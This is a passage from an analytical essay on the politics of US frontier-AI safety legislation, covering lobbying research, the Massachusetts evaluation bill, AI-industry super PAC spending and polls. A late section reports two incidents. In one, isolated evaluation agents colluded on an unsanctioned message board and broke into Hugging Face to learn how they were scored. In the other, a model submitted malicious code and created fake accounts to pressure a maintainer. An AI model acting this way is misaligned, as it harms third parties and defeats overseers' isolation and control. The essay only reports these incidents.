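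| SB 53, 2025 | Split | Safety groups in favour | Divided | Little | Reshaped |
| RAISE Act, 2025–26 | Mostly against | Safety groups in favour | Divided | Little | Reshaped |
| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour | Safety groups in favour | Divided | Little | Passed |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Split | Mostly against | Little visible role | Little | Killed |

Companies and digital-rights groups fought eight of these proposals together. Two are unfinished. Of the other six, three died and three passed, so it is too strong to say that this coalition usually wins. All three that died were in the United States, and the three that passed were in other countries. If nationality made no difference, the chance of the three deaths all landing on the three American proposals would be one in 20. That is suggestive, but searching a small table for patterns can easily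 turn up one like this.

Baker was talking about Washington, and his claim may be right there. A plausible reason is that a bill in Congress has to get past more veto points than a government bill in Canberra or London. Most of the companies are also American, so members of Congress hear from the companies' employees and investors as well as their lobbyists.

CALEA and FOSTA fit Baker's point about groups without industry support, because both passed after large companies had agreed to compromises. The proposed ban on state AI laws is an exception, because civil-society groups helped defeat it even though much of the AI industry wanted it. Governors and attorneys general sided with them, and they were a much broader set of groups than Baker had in mind. The American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of People with Disabilities, for example, signed a letter against preemption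 from The Tech Oversight Project (2026).

Baker's claim does not cover the state AI bills, since the most active civil-society groups supported them. Companies still got one of the four bills killed and two rewritten. They can therefore kill or reshape bills without help from privacy groups, at least when a sympathetic governor makes the final decision.

The table doesn't show which part of a coalition was responsible for the outcome. Most experts opposed each of the eight proposals that companies and groups fought together, so the experts' influence can't be separated from that of the companies and groups. The groups were also not fully independent of the companies. Baker recalled that Microsoft was "very supportive" of the civil-liberties groups in the 1990s and that technology companies had long backed such groups for business reasons.

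### How often lobbying changes anything

Political scientists have studied much larger samples. The best-known study, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, followed 98 issues from 1999 through 2002. To choose the issues, the researchers picked lobbyists at random from federal disclosure records, giving more weight to organizations that lobbied more, and asked each lobbyist about the issue they had worked on most recently. Most of these issues had never been in the news.

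After two years, nothing had changed on about seven in ten issues, and after four years nothing had changed on about six in ten. When policy did change, the change was usually large. This is the status quo advantage measured directly, and it is an uncomfortable benchmark for Baker's claim. A coalition that did nothing except pick the side of existing law would have won about 60% of the time, and the coalition of companies and digital-rights groups won three out of six. (The comparison is a bit unfair to the coalition, because several of its six proposals had got much further than a typical lobbying issue.)

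The study also compared the two sides' resources. The side that gave more in campaign donations won about half the time, as did the side that spent more on lobbying. The side with more high-level allies in government won nearly 80% of the time.

Money could still matter. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that existing law already reflects the advantages of the rich, so a wealthy group defending it may not need to spend much. Large companies and poor nonprofits also often work on the same side, which makes the sides' total resources more equal. Groups probably spend most when they expect to lose, which would hide some of the spending's effect. It is also unclear how much allied officials help a group win, because officials may join the side that is already winning.

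McKay (2012), in *Negative Lobbying and Policy Outcomes*, estimated from lobbyists' own accounts of federal proposals that it takes about three and a half lobbyists in favour of a proposal to offset one against it. On that estimate, opponents of a safety bill could be outnumbered three to one and still have the better odds. Companies face the same disadvantage when they want Congress to preempt state laws, which may be why they have done so much better in Sacramento and Albany than in Congress.

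### Loud issues and quiet ones

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) has a different explanation for who wins, based on how closely voters are watching. Culpepper compared rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and used newspaper coverage to measure public attention. The argument goes:

1. Most voters ignore technical rules about business, so politicians gain little by mastering them.
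2. Managers know the subject better than anyone else, and politicians and journalists defer to them.
3. The important decisions therefore happen in working groups and private meetings, where business is strong.
4. If the public starts to care, politicians can win votes by opposing business, and expertise and access count for less.

The rewriting of SB 53 and the RAISE Act fits this theory well. The amendments that weakened them came out of offices in Sacramento and Albany, and few voters knew what a chapter amendment was. FOSTA and the ban on state AI laws also fit, since both got a lot of attention and large companies lost. SOPA is harder to fit, because it got as much attention as technology policy ever gets and technology companies won. The film studios lost, so SOPA can also be called a defeat for business, but a theory that can count it either way doesn't help much in predicting the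 next case.

Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen tried to explain cases like SOPA in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020). They argue that platforms such as Amazon, Google and Uber have a source of power that older companies lacked. Hundreds of millions of people use these services every day and like them. A politician who threatens the service therefore annoys voters directly, so public attention can help the company instead of hurting it. Often the company doesn't have to organize anything, because politicians can guess how voters would react. Culpepper and Thelen add that this power weakens when people start to think of themselves as citizens rather than customers, for instance after a privacy scandal.

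In 2015 New York's mayor wanted to cap the number of Uber's cars. Uber added a mock option to its app that showed riders the long waits they could expect under the cap, and the city backed off. Three years later, with traffic worse and taxi drivers in serious financial trouble, the city imposed a cap.

TikTok fits the theory less well. In March 2024 the video app showed American users a notice urging them to call Congress about a bill to force its Chinese owner to sell it. Calls overwhelmed congressional offices, and the House committee approved the bill that same day by 50 to 0. The calls seem to have persuaded some members that the app could be used to manipulate Americans, which was the reason for the bill. The theory is also hard to test. If politicians give in before anyone complains, researchers have nothing to observe, and silence could equally mean that nobody wanted to regulate the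 company.

Many people use chatbots, but they lose nothing from a safety audit. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations* (2026) reported a July poll in which 61% of Massachusetts voters used AI tools monthly and 75% supported new safety rules for AI companies. Even if every non-user supported the rules, at least 36 of the 61 users in every hundred voters must have supported them too. People clearly don't lobby for a chatbot's maker just out of loyalty to the chatbot, though the 75% deserves some suspicion because Anthropic, which supported the rules, paid for the poll.

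### Do calls from constituents change votes?

Ordinary campaigns make it hard to tell whether lobbying changes votes, because organizers send people to the legislators they think they can persuade. A legislator who gets many calls and then votes as the organizers wanted may have been leaning that way already. Two experiments avoided this problem because the legislators were chosen at random.

Bergan (2009), in *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?*, worked with groups in New Hampshire that wanted smoke-free workplaces. The groups asked their members to email randomly chosen state representatives. On the key vote, support was roughly 20 percentage points higher among representatives assigned to get the emails than among the others. The sample was small, so the true effect could be much smaller.

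In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) tested whether phone calls from constituents change legislators' votes, using all 148 members of the Michigan legislature and a bill against bullying in schools. Callers reached constituents in randomly chosen districts and connected them to their legislator's office. The calls raised a legislator's chance of voting for the bill by about 12 percentage points. If every member of Michigan's 110-seat lower house got the calls, that would be about 13 extra votes, enough to decide many bills.

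I would expect much less from the same calls in a national fight, and so, probably, would most congressional staff.

A New Hampshire representative has about 3,300 constituents and almost no staff, so a handful of emails stands out. A member of the US House has about 760,000 constituents and staff who answer the phone all day. Members of Congress are also more likely to know already what their party and donors want. On a contested bill, the other side organizes calls too, whereas nobody ran a serious campaign against the anti-bullying bill.

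SOPA may have been an exception because most members of Congress had taken no public position, so calls could still sway them, and because they received millions of calls. Frontier AI bills in state legislatures look more like the experiments. Few voters contact a state senator about model evaluations, so a few dozen who did might have a real effect, in either direction.

### Massachusetts: the industry splits over outside evaluations

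The clearest recent test of a divided industry is a Massachusetts proposal by state senator Barry Finegold. His first version, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety*, would have required the largest developers to assess their own models and required a kill switch for the riskiest ones. By July 2026, the proposal was part of a large economic development bill, and the Senate had added a requirement that outsiders also assess the models.

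Under the amendment, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), the process for a large developer would be:

1. At least every 180 days, the developer publishes a report on the catastrophic risks that remain after its safeguards. The report also covers unreleased models that are much more capable than its public ones.
2. Within 30 days of each report, it hires an independent evaluator. There must be an evaluation at least every 120 days in any case.
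3. The evaluator gets access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted documents, and can put questions to the company. The company can insist that the evaluator read sensitive material on its premises.
4. The evaluator makes its own assessment of each kind of risk, considers whether the models could automate AI research, and states any disagreement with the developer's report.
5. The evaluator publishes its findings, with limited redactions, within 30 days of delivering them.

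A separate annual audit would check whether the company was following its own safety plan, much as in Illinois. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, notes that the state could not use the evaluators' findings to halt development. The proposal therefore lets outsiders examine more than Illinois does, but its response if they found a serious danger would be weaker than under SB 1047 or the FRONTIER Act. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, which supports the proposal, told GBH that some official should eventually have the power to block unsafe behaviour, and that no state bill then included such a power.

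Anthropic called the Massachusetts AI safety bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Safety groups including Encode and the Secure AI Project also supported it, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

According to Drecksler (2026), *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations*, Google objects that no testing standards exist yet, so nobody can be sure what the results mean or what counts as compliance. Opponents of SB 1047 made the same argument about immature science in 2024. It is weaker here because nothing in the amendment penalizes a developer for a bad evaluation. But Google's objection has some merit, because evaluations could begin on January 1, 2027, while the attorney general would have a year after the act took effect to publish standards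 for who is qualified to do them.

Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, told Ryan that Illinois's audit is like an annual car inspection, while the Massachusetts evaluations are like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. He said the evaluations would slow the release of models that defend against cyberattacks. The amendment doesn't require developers to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, so any delay would have to come from the work involved or from a company's reluctance to release a model just before a critical report.

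Fowler also argued that inconsistent state laws cause confusion, but a company can follow both states' rules at once, so it would be fairer to say that they create more work. A month earlier, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, had given a better reason in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, writing that states should not carry out highly technical reviews because federal experts have more resources and access to classified systems. That is persuasive about biological weapons and cyberattacks, though it would be more so if a federal law required such reviews.

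OpenAI also had a state-by-state strategy to protect. In *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, Bordelon (2026) described Lehane as persuading Democratic states to pass similar laws that would together form a national framework. Bordelon reported that California's and New York's laws largely reflected the company's preferences, and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. A stricter Massachusetts law would depart from the others and give other states a different model to copy.

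Anthropic's position had changed since 2024. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* that the company had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because precise test requirements would go out of date. Massachusetts avoids this problem by letting evaluators choose the tests. Anthropic had already asked for developers to disclose more about their evaluations when it endorsed SB 53.

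The rule would also cost Anthropic less than its rivals if they don't do anything similar now, because Anthropic already gives a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. A company can sincerely believe in outside evaluation and also like that its competitors would have to pay for it, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive matters.

Under the Massachusetts proposal, evaluators would certify their own independence and could take developers' money, much like the evaluators in the federal draft that got Anthropic into trouble in October. The attorney general would also have to explore licensing them. Encode, whose Nathan Calvin attacked the federal draft, supported the Massachusetts proposal. The federal draft would have taken powers away from the states and the Massachusetts proposal takes nothing away from anybody, so Encode's positions are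 less inconsistent than they seem.

As of early December the proposal was stuck. The House had passed its economic development bill on July 8 by 148 to 2, with no frontier AI rules in it. The Senate passed its version on July 24. On July 30 the House rejected the Senate's text, and each chamber named three members to negotiate (Massachusetts Legislature, *An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth*, 2026). Finegold is one of the six. Formal sessions used to end for the year on July 31, but new rules let legislators vote on negotiated bills after that date (Healy, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*, 2026).

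Massachusetts legislators have until January 5, 2027, when the session ends and unfinished bills die. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that on December 3 the House's lead negotiator said legislators might not finish all 12 of the bills then in negotiation, while one of the Senate's negotiators was optimistic. Governor Maura Healey, who is trying to attract AI companies, would also have to accept the safeguards, which she left out of her own proposal.

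Six negotiators can drop the AI rules in a private meeting, so no legislator would have to vote against AI safety in public. OpenAI and Google don't need to persuade them, because the rules would also fail if time ran out. A defeat would therefore be hard to interpret. *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (Daily Hampshire Gazette, 2026) reported that the same package also included a controversial Senate change to a voter-approved tax rebate law. A dispute over that change could defeat the AI rules without any action by the AI industry.

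## Election money, public opinion and AI incidents in 2026

Opponents of a law can argue that it is a bad law, or they can make its author afraid of losing the next election. This *electoral threat* can work even if few legislators are defeated. If a group spends millions of dollars against one legislator who wrote an AI bill, others may decide not to write one, even if they suspect that the first legislator would have lost anyway.

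In the 2026 elections, a super PAC network called Leading the Future threatened legislators in this way, and a rival network, Public First, offered to protect them.

### The two networks

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with $100 million, Fortune (2025) reported. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network wants light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws. It spends on Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and on Republicans through one called American Mission. The network also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*, a tracker of technology companies' political spending.

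The founders copied the design from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024 (NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI*). Fairshake raised a very large fund, supported friendly candidates in both parties and punished a few opponents.

Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Brad Carson, who campaigned against the June preemption draft, leads its Democratic arm, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads its Republican one. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action (WYSU, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections. That restriction probably matters less than it sounds, because using Anthropic's money for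 other expenses leaves the nonprofit more of its other donors' money for campaigns.

The two networks disagree less about policy than their advertising suggests. Both accept some safeguards and want to protect children online, according to a news story reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. They disagree mainly about preemption, or whether federal law should override state laws. Even there their positions overlap, because Public First opposes freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards" and so could accept limits on state laws in return for strong enough federal rules.

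### Why the published totals differ

By April 2026, Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). In early July, Citation Needed found only $75.8 million in the federal filings of the group's three super PACs. Those filings leave out the group's nonprofit, which may explain much of the difference.

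Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised over $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). A few days later, its three super PACs had reported raising $9.2 million and spending $20.8 million. Their reported spending could exceed their reported fundraising because super PACs must disclose large expenditures within a day or two but donations only monthly or quarterly.

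The most complete figure for spending is $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, which Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, takes from the tracker Tech Influence Watch. It covers AI super PACs of every kind over the whole election cycle. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, gives just over $29 million because that count includes only groups friendly to the industry. Sledge's figure of $50.7 million includes both networks but only their spending in primaries. Leading the Future spent about $10 million more in the general election, which leaves roughly $18 million of the $79 million for Public First's general-election spending and for groups outside both networks. (A still larger number, $112 million, appeared on election night in White, in *Election results*, but it combines AI money with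 cryptocurrency money.)

### The race against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores was running in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee almost always wins. According to Citation Needed, the network had spent $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans by early July. Almost all of that money went into this race.

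Counts of the money spent to help Bores vary much more:

- Sataua gives about $15 million, for Public First alone.
- City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) gives about $18 million, which includes a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen.
- Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives $19 million for all the super PACs that favour AI safety.
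- Leading the Future itself claimed $21 million from five groups, in a statement to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*.

Sledge's $21.3 million combines the two networks' spending for and against Bores, so it measures something different from the last of these figures, though the amounts are similar. It implies that Public First spent about $13 million, somewhat less than Sataua found. By any of these counts, Bores's allies spent far more than Leading the Future.

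The companies' employees did not all side with their executives. An early-June snapshot of Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows $186,000 in donations to Bores from people at Anthropic, but also $73,800 from people at Google and $57,500 from people at OpenAI.

Leading the Future's best-known advertisements against Bores focused on his past work for Palantir, a data company. A Think Big advertisement in January said he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars building technology for ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. City & State (2026) reported that Bores's campaign called this false and defamatory. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is one of Leading the Future's backers, so the network probably had no strong objection to people working there.

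On June 23 Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, won with 39% of the vote. Bores got 35%, and Jack Schlossberg came third with 11%. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counted the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive race. Nathan Calvin of Encode disagreed in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), saying that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash nearly put him in Congress.

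Neither account has much support. Lasher was the favourite, with endorsements from Governor Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and a $10 million contribution from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Calvin's account leaves out the $15 million or more that others spent to make Bores better known. In March, each network had shown Transformer a poll suggesting that its own advertisements were working, according to *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*.

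Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. Someone who cared only about AI safety could have voted for either candidate, so the result can't show whether voters punish or reward a legislator for regulating AI. Lasher said on election night that he wouldn't take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" on protecting children.

### Did the threat work on anyone else?

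Adam Kovacevich, head of Chamber of Progress, the trade group that opposed SB 1047, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". He said Leading the Future was warning politicians not to push AI regulation without consulting the industry, while Public First was promising to support them if they did. A week before the primary, Bores (2026) similarly argued in *The Nation* that a win would show other leaders that they could withstand the money.

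If the threat worked, its main effect would be to keep legislators from writing bills, which is hard to measure. Bores claimed that Democratic leaders were already telling candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI (Gizmodo). That would be a real effect, but he was campaigning on this issue and had a reason to describe the threat as powerful.

Several legislators still pursued AI regulation. In Utah, the White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia made the industry's money a campaign issue and won a state Senate race on the day Bores lost. Two weeks later, Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's audit law. OpenAI had endorsed that bill, so its sponsors had little to fear. This fits Kovacevich's description of the threat as aimed at people who regulate without the industry's agreement. Massachusetts is a better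 test of whether the threat deters legislators, because its Senate approved outside evaluations over OpenAI's objections a month after the New York primary.

### What happened in November

The industry's biggest bet on a competitive November race was in South Carolina. American Mission and a super PAC that promotes data centres spent $4.8 million over the cycle supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Sataua also reports the following results:

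| Race | Candidate supported | Source of the money | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican) | American Mission and a data-centre super PAC | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Public First | $274,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Florida's 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
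| Florida's 25th district | Scott Singer (Republican) | Public First | $857,000 | Lost to Moskowitz |
| Montana's 1st district | Aaron Flint (Republican) | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Conceded |

Public First called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an In These Times opinion article, made the same argument about technology money in general.

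The results in the table support this less than they seem. Democrats won both chambers, and most of the Republicans either network supported in close races lost. Public First's candidate in Florida also lost, to a Democrat whom Leading the Future had spent less than a third as much supporting. One would have to compare candidates like Graham with Republicans in similar seats who got no AI money to find out whether the money hurt them.

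Most of the money also went to races where its effect could not have been tested. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats and finished the cycle with just over $20 million unspent.

A super PAC can produce almost any success rate by backing candidates in safe seats. Suppose it gives $100,000 to each of 19 candidates who are certain to win and $5 million to one who loses. It can truthfully say that 95% of its candidates won, while a critic can point out that 72% of its money went to a loser. Neither figure shows whether the money changed any result.

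Donations to safe candidates may still buy influence. The members of Congress who took the money will vote on preemption in 2027, and some may feel grateful or expect more. Supporting them costs less than defeating an opponent, and it fits the finding by Baumgartner and colleagues that allies in government predict success much better than donations do. The elections are therefore decent evidence that AI money could not rescue Republicans in a bad year, but poor evidence that it bought no influence. Votes in the next Congress will be better evidence of whether it did.

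### What the public thinks

Opinion polls in 2026 were consistently unfriendly to AI. AP-NORC (October 2026) reported its main result in the title, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Rogelberg and Rouhandeh cite three others, and the Massachusetts poll that Anthropic paid for makes a useful comparison:

| Poll, 2026 | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
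| NBC News, March | US voters | Whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 57% thought so |
| Massachusetts poll, July | State voters | New safety rules for AI companies | 75% in favour |
| CNN, September | Americans | Fears and concerns about AI's growth | Over 75% had them |
| AP-NORC, October | US adults | The pace of AI's development | Most thought it too fast |
| Blue Rose Research | More than 6,000 people | The importance of 39 issues | AI came 29th |

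Only the Massachusetts poll asked about safety rules, and the others measured unease about AI. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may have no opinion on outside audits, or may be thinking mainly of jobs or schoolwork. Answers can also depend heavily on the wording, as they did in the polls on SB 1047.

The Blue Rose result is the most relevant to an electoral threat. AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue, but voters still ranked 28 issues above it. Suppose 75 of every 100 voters favour a safety bill and 25 oppose it, but only two supporters and three opponents would change their vote over it. A legislator who backs the bill then loses one vote overall for every 100 voters. A small group that cares a lot, or an advertising campaign that can create one, may therefore matter more than a large majority in a poll. Smith also found that AI was rarely the headline issue in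 the campaign.

People did vote on one part of the subject, data centres. On November 3 they sided against them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan, and Rouhandeh reports that seven in ten Americans oppose building them in their communities. Data centres affect the people who live near them, but nobody can point to a local harm from leaving frontier models unaudited. In Utah, residents argued about the size of one planned project and how much water it would use, which has little to do with whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

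This anger could help safety bills anyway. Candidates who don't want a nickname like Graham's have a reason to distance themselves from AI companies, and voting for an audit requirement is one way to do that. It is still unclear whether many legislators think this way.

### The July break-in and California's lawsuit

Supporters of regulation have often assumed that a serious incident would move legislators faster than any campaign, and an incident in July 2026 offered a test. During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI was supposed to have isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.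 About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". On November 16 California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

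Anthropic also had an incident that month. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the company's Claude Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) says that no harm resulted. So Anthropic, the main corporate supporter of Public First, could not present the problem as OpenAI's alone.

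There is little evidence that these events changed legislators' minds. California and New York had enacted their frontier laws months earlier, and Pritzker signed Illinois's on July 6. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act introduced it on July 23, but they had published a draft in early June. Lori Trahan said the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model motivated her. That is some evidence that a demonstration of a model's abilities may persuade a legislator before anything goes wrong, though it is one person's account of her own reasons.

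The timing fits Massachusetts better, since its Senate approved outside evaluations on July 24. But the House rejected the Senate's text six days later, and the timing alone can't show why senators voted as they did. In Congress, the Senate talks stalled in September, and Republican leaders still doubted that a law was needed. There was no sudden shift among members after the break-in like the rush to oppose SOPA.

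One possible reason is that the victim, Hugging Face, was a technology company. Senators considering FOSTA heard from a mother whose daughter had been murdered, and Hugging Face had no comparable loss to describe. The incident was also complicated, and a member of Congress could reasonably conclude that OpenAI should run its tests more carefully and that no new law was needed.

If California wins its lawsuit, opponents of new rules can say that existing law was enough to hold a developer responsible, and if it loses, supporters can say that existing law has a gap. In either case, the suit is better evidence of how state officials reacted than of how legislators did.

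### Users who won't defend the product

In 2012, Wikipedia and Google asked people to protect websites they liked from a proposed law, and millions did. Leading the Future could not buy that kind of public support with $100 million, and it paid for advertisements about immigration instead.

In 2026, political groups allied with the AI industry often avoided mentioning AI. Before a Texas primary in March, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The advertisement mentioned technology investment and defeating China but not AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and Gober won the nomination. The omission doesn't prove that the network thought AI was unpopular, since any sensible group would choose messages that appeal to Republicans in a Republican primary. But the organizers of the 2012 protest probably wouldn't have left the internet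 out of their campaign.

An order to suspend a popular AI model might take away a chatbot that many people use, which a safety plan or an audit doesn't do. The FRONTIER Act would allow such orders, and the first one could give an AI company its first real chance to ask its users for help.
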